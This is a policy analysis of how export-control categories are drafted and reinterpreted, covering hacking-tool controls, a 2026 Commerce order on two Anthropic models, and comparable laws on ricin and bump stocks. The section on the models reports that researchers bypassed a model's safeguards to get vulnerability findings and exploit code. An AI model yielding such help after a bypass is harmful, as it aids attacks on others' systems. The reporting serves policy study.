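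Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, sent one of the more detailed comments. His group had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to study the security of "smart grid" devices. The agreement stopped the group from relying on the exemption for published work, and many of his graduate students were foreign, so discussing the results with them could be a deemed export. He also described experts who use unpublished material to teach paid courses at security conferences. Another of his examples was defenders who run captured malware in a sealed "sandbox" to watch what it does, since a sandbox is arguably "specially designed" to communicate with intrusion software.

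Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security company Core Security, gave Bratus another example, in which an American company wants its foreign subsidiary to check 3,000 devices for a newly discovered flaw. The American company owns a suitable testing tool but must wait for a licence to send it, and criminals can use the flaw in the meantime.

Bratus quoted the bureau's own answers to common questions, which make it possible to check many of these fears.

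| Activity | The bureau's answer in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in software | No licence needed |
| Presenting research at an open conference | No licence needed |
| Exporting antivirus software | Not covered |
| Privately reporting a flaw to a foreign company | No licence for the exploit, but unpublished information on developing it might need one |
| Giving a foreign student in the US unpublished source code for a controlled tool | Licence needed |
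| Sending a controlled tool to the company's own office abroad | Licence needed |

So the bureau itself accepted that the rule would affect bug reports, foreign students and companies' internal security work. Other parts of Bratus's reading seem too broad. He thought the rule would control the functions of free testing tools such as Nmap, but published software was exempt. He also counted the installer of BlackICE, an early personal firewall, as controlled, but Anderson put BlackICE outside the entry.

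Commenters generally have good reason to read a proposed rule at its broadest. An unnecessary warning does them little harm, but if they stay quiet and officials interpret the rule harshly, they may have missed their best chance of an exemption. Companies that sell testing tools also save money if the rule is narrower, and researchers who expect no trouble have little reason to comment. The number of comments is therefore a better measure of how many people felt threatened than of how much work the rule would have stopped.

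The joint comment from Anderson and the five groups is more persuasive on this point because they wanted a control on spyware to survive. They still asked the bureau to restore Wassenaar's exemption for mass-market software and to limit the technology control to government users and to military or police purposes. Restoring the exemption would have exempted few of the products that governments buy. FinFisher, for example, sold only to government agencies, charged at least €1,170 for each targeted device and provided extensive support. But the exemption would also have covered BlackShades, a $40 spying program that attackers linked to governments had used against dissidents.

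The same proposal's entry on internet monitoring drew far fewer comments. It covered only systems that performed every function on a list, including mapping the relationships between people, and only on networks that carried traffic for a whole country or large region. This precise wording probably helped limit the objections, though far fewer people build such systems than test software for flaws.

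### The British reading

The United States adopted the entry later than European Union members, which had applied it since the start of 2015, so people could compare the American proposal with rules already in force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2015), a digital rights group that joined Anderson's comment, argued that Britain's version left out exploits and vulnerability reports while the American one seemed to include them. This overstated the difference, since the American bureau also said that exploits could be exported freely. The clearest difference was that Britain kept the mass-market exemption and the United States proposed to drop it.

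The University of Cambridge Research Operations Office (2015) passed on guidance to its researchers that September in which British officials explained how they interpreted the intrusion software controls. Their interpretation was narrower than the American proposal but still covered some of the same work. Tom Cross of the security company Drawbridge complained in iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* that testing tools outside the mass-market exemption needed a licence even when a company sent them to its own staff abroad. Research could also need a licence if it explained how to defeat a computer's protections and run outside instructions.

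The guidance suggested leniency for a demonstration that only launched a calculator. Cross objected that an exploit that opens the calculator works the same way as one that runs something malicious. He was right about the technology, which is why researchers use the calculator to prove that an exploit works. British officials seem to have added a test of harm that the definition lacked. This was a sensible way to narrow the entry, but the guidance wasn't legally binding and advised exporters to consult a lawyer.

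A later British government blog post, *Exporting software and technical information* (2016), may have made it unclear again what the entry controlled. One of its examples of an export was a small firm sharing software designed to change users' data and avoid monitoring tools. Such software closely resembles intrusion software itself, which the entry didn't control. The example illustrated what an export is and didn't say that the firm needed a licence, but a small business could easily have missed the distinction.

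### Work that people gave up

On 3 September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own, a contest in Japan where hackers look for flaws in popular software and mobile devices. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the “Intrusion”*, the company had spent more than $1 million on legal fees trying to comply with Japan's version of the controls, and feared that it could not. This is much stronger evidence than a prediction in a comment, because the company had spent heavily to avoid withdrawing. But it concerned Japan's rules, not the American proposal, and it doesn't show that Japanese officials would have refused a licence. The account also comes from a law firm that was urging companies to prepare for the next American proposal.

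iTnews reported a second case, in which a British researcher withheld details of the exploits in an academic paper in July 2015 for fear of breaking the rules. Published research was generally exempt, so the fear may have come from misunderstanding the law. The British guidance seems to have appeared too late to help. Even so, the researcher kept the details back, and a rule that people misread can deter work it doesn't cover.

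These two cases show that some deterrence happened, but they are little evidence of how common it was. Commerce's request for comments was partly a survey, in which it asked companies how many extra licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate research. But the respondents chose themselves, so their answers can't be used to estimate an effect on the whole field. Ruohonen and Kimppa mention surveys by advocacy groups and academic studies of the trade in hacking tools, but describe knowledge of that trade as extremely limited. A better survey would ask a random sample of researchers, in countries with and without the control, what they had shared before and after it took effect.

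Officials were guessing too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security finished its revised rule in 2022, it had no shipment records for the new entries on intrusion software. It started with about $55.7 billion in exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, assumed that 12.1 percent needed licences, as for exports generally, and took $40,000 as the value of a typical shipment:

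$55.7 billion × 0.121 ÷ $40,000 ≈ 168,000 shipments.

The bureau then assumed that 0.6 percent of these, or about 1,010, could use a new licence exception. The result depends mostly on that assumed percentage, so it is less precise than it looks. The bureau also estimated that compliance would cost $2,520 a year, which one commenter called a gross underestimate. The bureau replied that no commenter had supplied data to support this or offered another figure.

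### Rewriting the entry

Commerce dropped its proposal in July 2015 and said it would write another. It then decided that the international text was part of the problem, and American negotiators asked the other Wassenaar states to change it. They tried to remove the term "intrusion software" altogether but failed. In December 2017 the members published three narrower changes instead:

- The entries for equipment and software now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, replacing the broader phrases about operating and communicating with it. A sandbox that only observes malware fits the new wording less easily.
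- The technology control no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- The software entry excluded products designed only to provide basic updates.

The second change let the American researcher explain the flaw to the German company without a licence. The exclusion depends on purpose, so she could still need a licence to sell the same explanation to a spyware company. Ruohonen and Kimppa thought the line remained open to interpretation. Some later commenters wanted the exclusion to cover routine sharing of information that wasn't tied to a particular flaw or attack. The bureau answered that the control had never covered much of this sharing, and promised more guidance instead of changing the rule.

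The United States adopted the revised text in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports without a licence but has several limits.

| Buyer or use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | Yes |
| The government of a country on US lists of security or weapons concerns, or someone acting for it | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
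| A private buyer in a country of national security concern or under a US arms embargo | Yes, except for banks, insurers, medical institutions, subsidiaries of US companies, and disclosure or incident response |
| Other buyers | Usually no |
| Any buyer, if the seller has reason to know that the tool will be used without the system owner's permission | Yes |

As with encryption in 2000, officials had kept a broad definition but narrowed its effect by making the restrictions depend on the customer. They received 12 comments this time, down from almost 300 six years earlier. The drop suggests that the changes had dealt with the main complaints, but some of the original critics may have lost interest.

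The exception is still complicated. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that ACE depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to have minimal impact. Law firms sell advice on complicated rules, so DLA Piper had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the bureau needed 34 questions and answers to explain the rule in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). In May 2022 the bureau also corrected a passage that had accidentally made the exception too broad and restored an unrelated entry it had deleted by mistake.

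One burden on researchers remained. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws had complained that it would have to check whether each person worked for a government. The bureau agreed that such checks would sometimes be necessary, but it kept the requirement because it feared that foreign governments would otherwise obtain hacking tools through individuals.

### What spyware sellers still need a licence for

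As written, the revised entry still covers the most important parts of the spyware business. FinSpy Master commanded infected devices and FinFly Web delivered spyware to them, so both would fit the 2017 wording. The program on the victim's phone generally remains outside the entry, as it did in 2013. The bureau treats a program as uncontrolled intrusion software even if it also commands or delivers other intrusion software. A seller might exploit this by moving more functions onto the victim's device, though its customer would still need some way to control them.

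The last limit on ACE fits the original purpose well because it distinguishes a company that hires a security tester, and so agrees to the intrusion, from a dissident whose phone a government infects. Read literally, it means that a spyware seller usually needs a licence even when its customer is a friendly police force with a warrant, because the phone's owner hasn't given permission. In 2022 the bureau added a similar limit to the exception for encryption products, so that sellers couldn't avoid the ACE limit by adding encryption to their tools.

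Commerce said the American rule should help ensure that US companies were not "fueling authoritarian practices", according to Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021). But the best-known sellers in the original debate were European, so their exports depended mainly on European licensing offices. Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, was still outside Wassenaar in 2019. A licence requirement also allows officials to refuse a sale but doesn't oblige them to. Their decisions on applications from spyware companies would be much better evidence of how the control affected the trade than the comments, which came mostly from people the control was never meant to target.

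## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

The control on hacking tools took almost eight years to get from an international agreement into American rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models three days after their release, largely because of what hackers might do with them. It did this without changing any regulation, by applying existing terms such as "export" and "technology" to a service that people use over the internet.

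### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, an American company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards that block many requests about computer security. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or releasing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated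 in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier AI model.

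Commerce undid the order in two more letters. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change both the licence requirements and the list. Fable stayed under the original restriction until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models. Fable's users regained access the next day.

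### Two accounts of one bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Another official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark repeated in IAPP's *The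 global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic had already given its account on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor, already known and within reach of other public models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to every company, recalling products over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry.

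Anthropic spent two weeks testing, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including rivals' products, found the same flaws and that every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, knowing that it would also refuse harmless programming requests more often.

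The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence on whether this bypass gave an attacker anything new, although Anthropic is an interested party. Officials also worried about the safeguards themselves. If one person can get harmless help past a filter, someone else may get dangerous help, and the model beneath Fable's safeguards was Mythos. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

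The government published no technical evaluation that could settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said a different part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, but outsiders can't tell how large the government thought this one was without seeing its report.

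It is also unclear why the order ended when it did. The new filter is consistent with Sacks's promise, but Lutnick's letter of 26 June also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The company had agreed to give officials earlier access to powerful models and to provide computing power for government research.

Some observers suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute about limits on military use of its models. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those measures "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's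 measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling concerned government purchasing and doesn't establish why a different department, Commerce, acted in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by explaining the threat and what would end the restriction.

### The regulation and the statute

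Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which controls exports for military-intelligence uses or users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It also allows is-informed letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to those uses or users. A letter that kept the models from Chinese military intelligence would have fitted easily within this section, but Lutnick's also covered civilians such as a dentist in Lisbon or a Canadian engineer in Seattle.

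The government's best answer is the risk of "diversion." The dentist could give a password to a Russian agency, and Anthropic had no reliable way of knowing who was typing. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. People can divert almost anything, so if the mere possibility is enough, the regulation's list of countries no longer has any limiting effect.

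The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, is part of the 2018 mandate on emerging technology and allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security. A model that outperforms nearly all human experts at finding software flaws plausibly qualifies, so the procedure is a bigger problem here than the wording.

Four House members, two from each party, raised that problem on 18 June in a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 statute requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters don't require one. That may be a good answer about section 744.22, but it doesn't settle the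 question about the 2018 statute.

Commerce cited the 2018 mandate in a private letter, which let it name two products without publishing the kind of technical description that had delayed earlier controls. Other developers had to guess whether their own models had the ability that had worried officials.

### What a user receives

An export control must also apply to something that can be exported. The regulations control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say in his letter what other item Fable and Mythos were required for. The definition of technology does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, when the drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of chatbots. The firm also points out that Commerce had previously tried to control only a model's weights, not the model itself, under a rule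 it then abandoned.

People use Fable by sending questions to a server, so the model's weights stay where they are. The order defined an export partly as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", as quoted in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. IAPS found it unclear whether those words covered remote use. Anthropic assumed that they did, which was prudent because it had minutes to decide and faced penalties if it was wrong. The company therefore applied the widest reading of the order, though nobody had ruled that this reading was correct.

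A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis but much less effect. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that it would have applied only to foreign Anthropic employees with access to the weights. It might also have denied access to some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Commerce's earlier guidance counts against the wider reading. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website at the end of June. In January 2026, the House passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, to let Commerce control remote access to restricted items (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Critics of the order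 cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt.

When foreigners are already inside the United States, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this term closely. In 2016 the bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source, and a Fable user receives even less than object code.

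| What changes hands | How the earlier rules and opinions treat it |
|---|---|
| A copy of controlled technology sent abroad | An export |
| Controlled source code shown to a foreign colleague in the US | A deemed export |
| Object code given to the same colleague | Not a deemed export |
| Model weights opened to a foreign employee in the US | Probably a release, if the weights are controlled |
| Use of software on an American server from abroad | Not an export, if no technology or source code goes with it |
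| An answer that contains controlled technical information | Arguably an export of that information |

The encryption cases don't help Commerce much. They concerned programs that a foreign reader could copy and keep, so the export was easy to identify even when controlling it was unwise. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts those programs with Fable, a continuously available service that anyone can use from anywhere.

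The export rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely, and Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence is awkward because the public had received Fable's answers but not the model. But the government would also have difficulty, because if giving a user access to Fable counts as releasing the model, Anthropic had already released it to the world on 9 June, three days before anyone needed a licence.

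### The best case for the order

Rozenshtein suggests the most promising argument for the government, which is based on the model's output. An answer can be information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the user plainly receives it. For example, Commerce already controls technology for developing intrusion software. If a foreign user got instructions from Fable for writing such a program, those instructions might need a licence, just as they would in an engineer's email.

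On this view, remote access matters only because it produces controlled answers, and the old opinions on cloud software are irrelevant. This view also matches what officials said they feared. But the letter restricted the models rather than any class of answer, and it named no controlled item that the answers would help to build. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking. Banning all of it for foreigners would be justified only as a precaution, because the safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The argument therefore depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. It would also support a much narrower order, since the existing rules on intrusion software exempt vulnerability reports and allow many sales to ordinary foreign customers.

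Another argument relies on distillation, which means training a second model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way, so it can't easily dismiss the danger. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, supplying them starts to resemble transferring the model in pieces. Harvard Law Review replies that object code can also be reverse-engineered, with effort, yet the rules don't count giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The distillation argument also supports limits on mass querying better than a ban on every foreign user, because one person asking for a recipe isn't copying the model.

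Some defenders of the order argued mainly that officials needed to act quickly. An export lawyer argues in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and judge the technical merits later. Once a hostile agency has received an answer from a model, officials can't take it back by issuing a warning. That is a good reason for a short-term emergency power, but it doesn't show whether the export rules contain one for remote access.

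Other laws were no better suited. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could have added the models to its control list. Mayer Brown mentions the list's temporary category, 0Y521, which officials could use once they knew which technical features concerned them. A listing would have required a public description, from which every developer could have learned where the limit was.

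### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion had built its product on Fable and had staff in Canada who lost access. It asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

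A week later the order was no longer in force, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit had been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may get a company better results, and faster, than going to court. That is probably sound advice for any single company, but if every company follows it, no court will ever test Commerce's reading of "export".

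The episode is weak evidence about what the law permits, but better evidence about what officials can do before anyone decides whether they acted lawfully. Commerce applied a category written for transfers of goods and know-how to a web service, contrary to opinions on its own website, and its reading held for eighteen days because the one company that received the letter obeyed it. The department widened the category by reinterpreting it, since the text of the regulations stayed the same. A single letter can't establish a trend, however. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, in which case the widened category contained only two products.

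Commerce also did not give up the reading when it ended the order. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the final letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for the models, which implies that the company had needed one before.

### What changed afterwards

The main effect of the private letter to one company was to give the whole industry an incentive to join a scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the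 dissemination of the models".

OpenAI had already felt some of that pressure. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that in late June OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the first users of its new model. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step, and no public export order required it. Counting is-informed letters would therefore miss part of the June order's influence.

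Congress could have settled the legal question through the remote-access bill, but the House and Senate had written different versions. The House text appears to cover software services, which would give Commerce clear authority over access to AI models. The Senate's version covers only rented computing infrastructure and only users connected with a few countries, including China and Russia. IAPS recommended extending it to managed services on which customers train models, and urged Congress to set careful limits if it also covered software. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The export measures that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill in July dealt with chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026).

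Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. No export rule on access to those models appears to have been published by early December. Commerce's November rule restricted remote access to computing power instead, by requiring licences for chips. Because chips have to be shipped, Commerce could restrict their remote use without claiming that the use itself was an export.

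## Drafting choices compared across the cases

Commerce's power over Fable depended on how officials read the old term "export". The table compares that episode with the other categories and adds two American criminal laws, on ricin and on machine guns, which are worded far more precisely than most export controls.

| Case | How the law defined the thing | Who could reinterpret it | Direction of drift | Route | What stopped or reversed it |
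|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1954–2000 | Capability, with no minimum strength | State, later Commerce | Wider, then much narrower | New civilian uses, then amendment | A pending bill, lawsuits, foreign competition |
| Computers, 1993–2006 | Speed threshold | Nobody, short of a new number | Wider, then narrower | Faster machines, then amendment | Higher limits |
| AI chips, 2022–2026 | Performance thresholds | Commerce, by letter | Narrower, then wider | Redesigned chips, then amendment and letters | Looser licensing policy |
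| UN definition of mass-destruction weapons, from 1948 | Weapon types, plus comparable effects | Governments acting together | None | None | No agreement on any new weapon |
| US mass-destruction offence, from 1994 | Weapon types, partly borrowed from a gun law | Prosecutors and courts | Mostly wider | Amendment | Nothing |
| US chemical weapons offence (*Bond*) | Toxic chemicals, judged by purpose | Prosecutors and courts | Wider, then narrower | Unusually broad use, then reinterpretation | Supreme Court |
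| Fentanyl, 2025 | Presidential label | Agencies | Wider on paper | Executive order | Nothing, though prosecutors kept to drug charges |
| Military catch-all clauses | End use and end user | Commerce, by letter | Wider | Amendment and letters | A trade agreement, for the 2025 software letters |
| Emerging technology, from 2018 | Undefined phrase | Commerce, with other departments | Narrow in practice | Few rules issued | The need for a published technical description |
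| Satellites, 1998–2014 | Type | Congress | Wider, then narrower | Amendment | A new statute |
| Intrusion software, 2013–2021 | Capability | National licensing offices | Narrower | Guidance, then amendment | Comments stopped the broad US proposal |
| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | "Export" and "technology" | Commerce, by letter | Wider for 18 days | Reinterpretation | Commerce withdrew the order |
| Ricin, 2005–2018 | Reference to a numbered list | Courts | Narrower | The list moved | Congress corrected the reference |
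| Machine guns, 2018–2024 | Mechanism | The federal firearms agency and courts | Wider, then back | Reinterpretation | Supreme Court |

The number of people who had to agree to a new reading seems to have mattered at least as much as the wording. A few Commerce officials could act on an "unacceptable risk" by letter, and they did so more and more broadly. The UN's clause on future weapons is just as open-ended, but dozens of governments must agree to apply it, and they have never used it to cover a new weapon.

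The fourteen cases are better evidence of how a drafting choice can fail than of how often it does. All but one are wholly or partly American, and many are well known because somebody complained or sued. Drafters also tend to use numbers for things engineers can measure and vague terms for dangers they can't yet describe, so a vague category might have widened or narrowed in enforcement however carefully Congress had written it. Lobbying, courts and markets were usually changing too, as they were when encryption controls loosened. Official evaluations don't help, because GAO found that State and Commerce had not assessed whether their controls worked.

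### Closed lists and the missing ricin

A closed list covers only what it names, so an exporter can check it without asking anybody, and officials have to amend it to cover more. The Obama administration tried to move the munitions list in this direction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. The old list relied on general descriptions and on whether an item was designed for military use. Officials wanted a "positive" list based on objective technical limits. They also planned three tiers of control but postponed them, reportedly because they would have had to assign every item to a tier before publishing any revised category.

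Lists fail when they omit something new, as the chemical schedules omitted Novichok. They can also fail through poor record-keeping. In 2001 Congress made it a crime for certain people, including convicted felons, to possess dangerous biological agents on a list kept by the health department. In 2002 it extended the crime to anyone who hadn't registered. The statute cited the list by its location in the federal regulations, so Congress had to update the citation whenever the list moved.

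The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) traces the problem to a cross-reference. In 2004 Congress changed it to cite sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the health regulations. Three months later the department reformatted those regulations and put the list that included ricin in section 73.3.

In February 2017 William Christopher Gibbs, a Georgia man, drove himself to hospital after apparently trying to make ricin and getting it on himself. Police found a bottle in his car that tested positive for ricin, and prosecutors charged him with possessing it without registration. The government argued that leaving ricin out would be absurd, but Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge in September 2018 because neither section mentioned ricin. In a passage quoted by WSOC-TV, Story wrote that Congress had had 14 years to correct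 the statute and might have decided that possession alone was not blameworthy enough to be a federal crime.

Story's suggestion gave Congress too much credit, because the committee said Congress clearly had not intended the omission. The blog emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* (2018) argued that the ruling left a whole list of human pathogens and toxins, even smallpox, free of control. The gap was smaller than the post suggested, because smallpox has its own offence and another section punishes possessing any biological agent for use as a weapon. Precise wording did protect Gibbs from the charge, but only after he had spent 20 months in jail, according to the Associated Press's *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018).

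By 2021 the U.S. Code referred to the whole of part 73, so the department can now renumber the part's sections without changing the crime. It can also widen the crime by adding an agent to the list, without a vote in Congress. Copying the list into the statute would prevent that, but Congress would then have to pass a law to add each new agent.

### A machine gun defined by its trigger

In 1934 Congress restricted machine guns, which it defined by mechanism as guns that fire more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets an ordinary semi-automatic rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun. It replaces the part that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the gun can slide. The recoil from each shot pushes the gun back and releases the trigger. The shooter's other hand then pushes the gun forward until the trigger hits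 the stationary finger and the gun fires again.

The federal firearms agency, the ATF, concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people and wound more than 500. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban the devices, but none became law. In 2018 the ATF reinterpreted the 1934 definition of a machine gun to include bump stocks and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them or risk prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who favoured a ban, warned that the agency had no power to impose one.

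Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks and sued, and six Supreme Court justices agreed with him in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that each bump is a separate function of the trigger because the trigger resets between shots. He also reasoned that the firing wasn't automatic, because the shooter must keep pushing the gun forward with the right force. He compared it to the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds the trigger and works the pump. The ATF accepted that this shotgun did not fire automatically.

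Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, read "function of the trigger" as what the shooter does to start the firing. The president of the National Rifle Association had proposed the phrase in 1934 and used it interchangeably with "a single pull." Lower courts had also split, so even this mechanical definition allowed two readings.

The definition eventually stopped the agency from criminalizing people for keeping devices it had repeatedly approved. But that took more than five years from the new rule, and it worked only because Cargill could get a judge to review the agency's reading, which Karn could not do with his encryption disk. The ruling also left a dangerous gap. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. The campaign group Everytown's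 *The Supreme Court Struck Down the Federal Ban on Bump Stocks* estimated that the decision might immediately affect up to 34 states. Amending the law would have been more secure than reinterpreting it, and Alito thought Congress might already have done so if the ATF had kept to its old reading.

Thomas noted that Congress could have used a rate of fire instead. According to Sotomayor's dissent, an ordinary shooter fires an AR-15 rifle about 60 times a minute and a professional up to 180. A bump stock allows 400 to 800, and the military's M16 fires 700 to 950. A limit of 300 would fall between the two groups, but if it applied to what a gun can do, it might also cover ordinary rifles, because a skilled shooter can bump fire an unmodified one by hooking a finger through a belt loop. The drafter would have to specify the type of shooter and the firing technique.

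### Catching broadly and releasing by rule

Many control-list entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item. In a 2013 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that the phrase had no "natural" meaning and that inconsistent readings had put some companies at a disadvantage. The rule gave the phrase a new two-stage definition.

1. It catches any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item, however minor.
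2. It then releases a part, accessory or piece of software that meets any one of several conditions:
   - Officials have ruled that it isn't specially designed.
   - It is on a short list of simple hardware, such as screws and nut plates.
   - It is equivalent to a part already in production for an uncontrolled product, or for certain lightly controlled ones.
   - Documents from its development show that the designers meant it at least partly for such products, or for no particular product.

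The bureau widened the first stage of the definition so that ten people with the same facts would reach the same answer. An earlier draft had covered parts "necessary" for a listed item to function as designed. Commenters asked whether that included anti-lock brakes or airbags modified for a military vehicle. The bureau agreed that the word was ambiguous and removed it, so the definition now covers both unless a release applies.

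The releases also limit how much the definition can widen over time. If designers planned a part for both civilian and military products, it doesn't become controlled just because armies start buying more of it. A part that began as military can be released from control once a manufacturer uses it in an ordinary civilian product. The definition should therefore tend to narrow as technology spreads.

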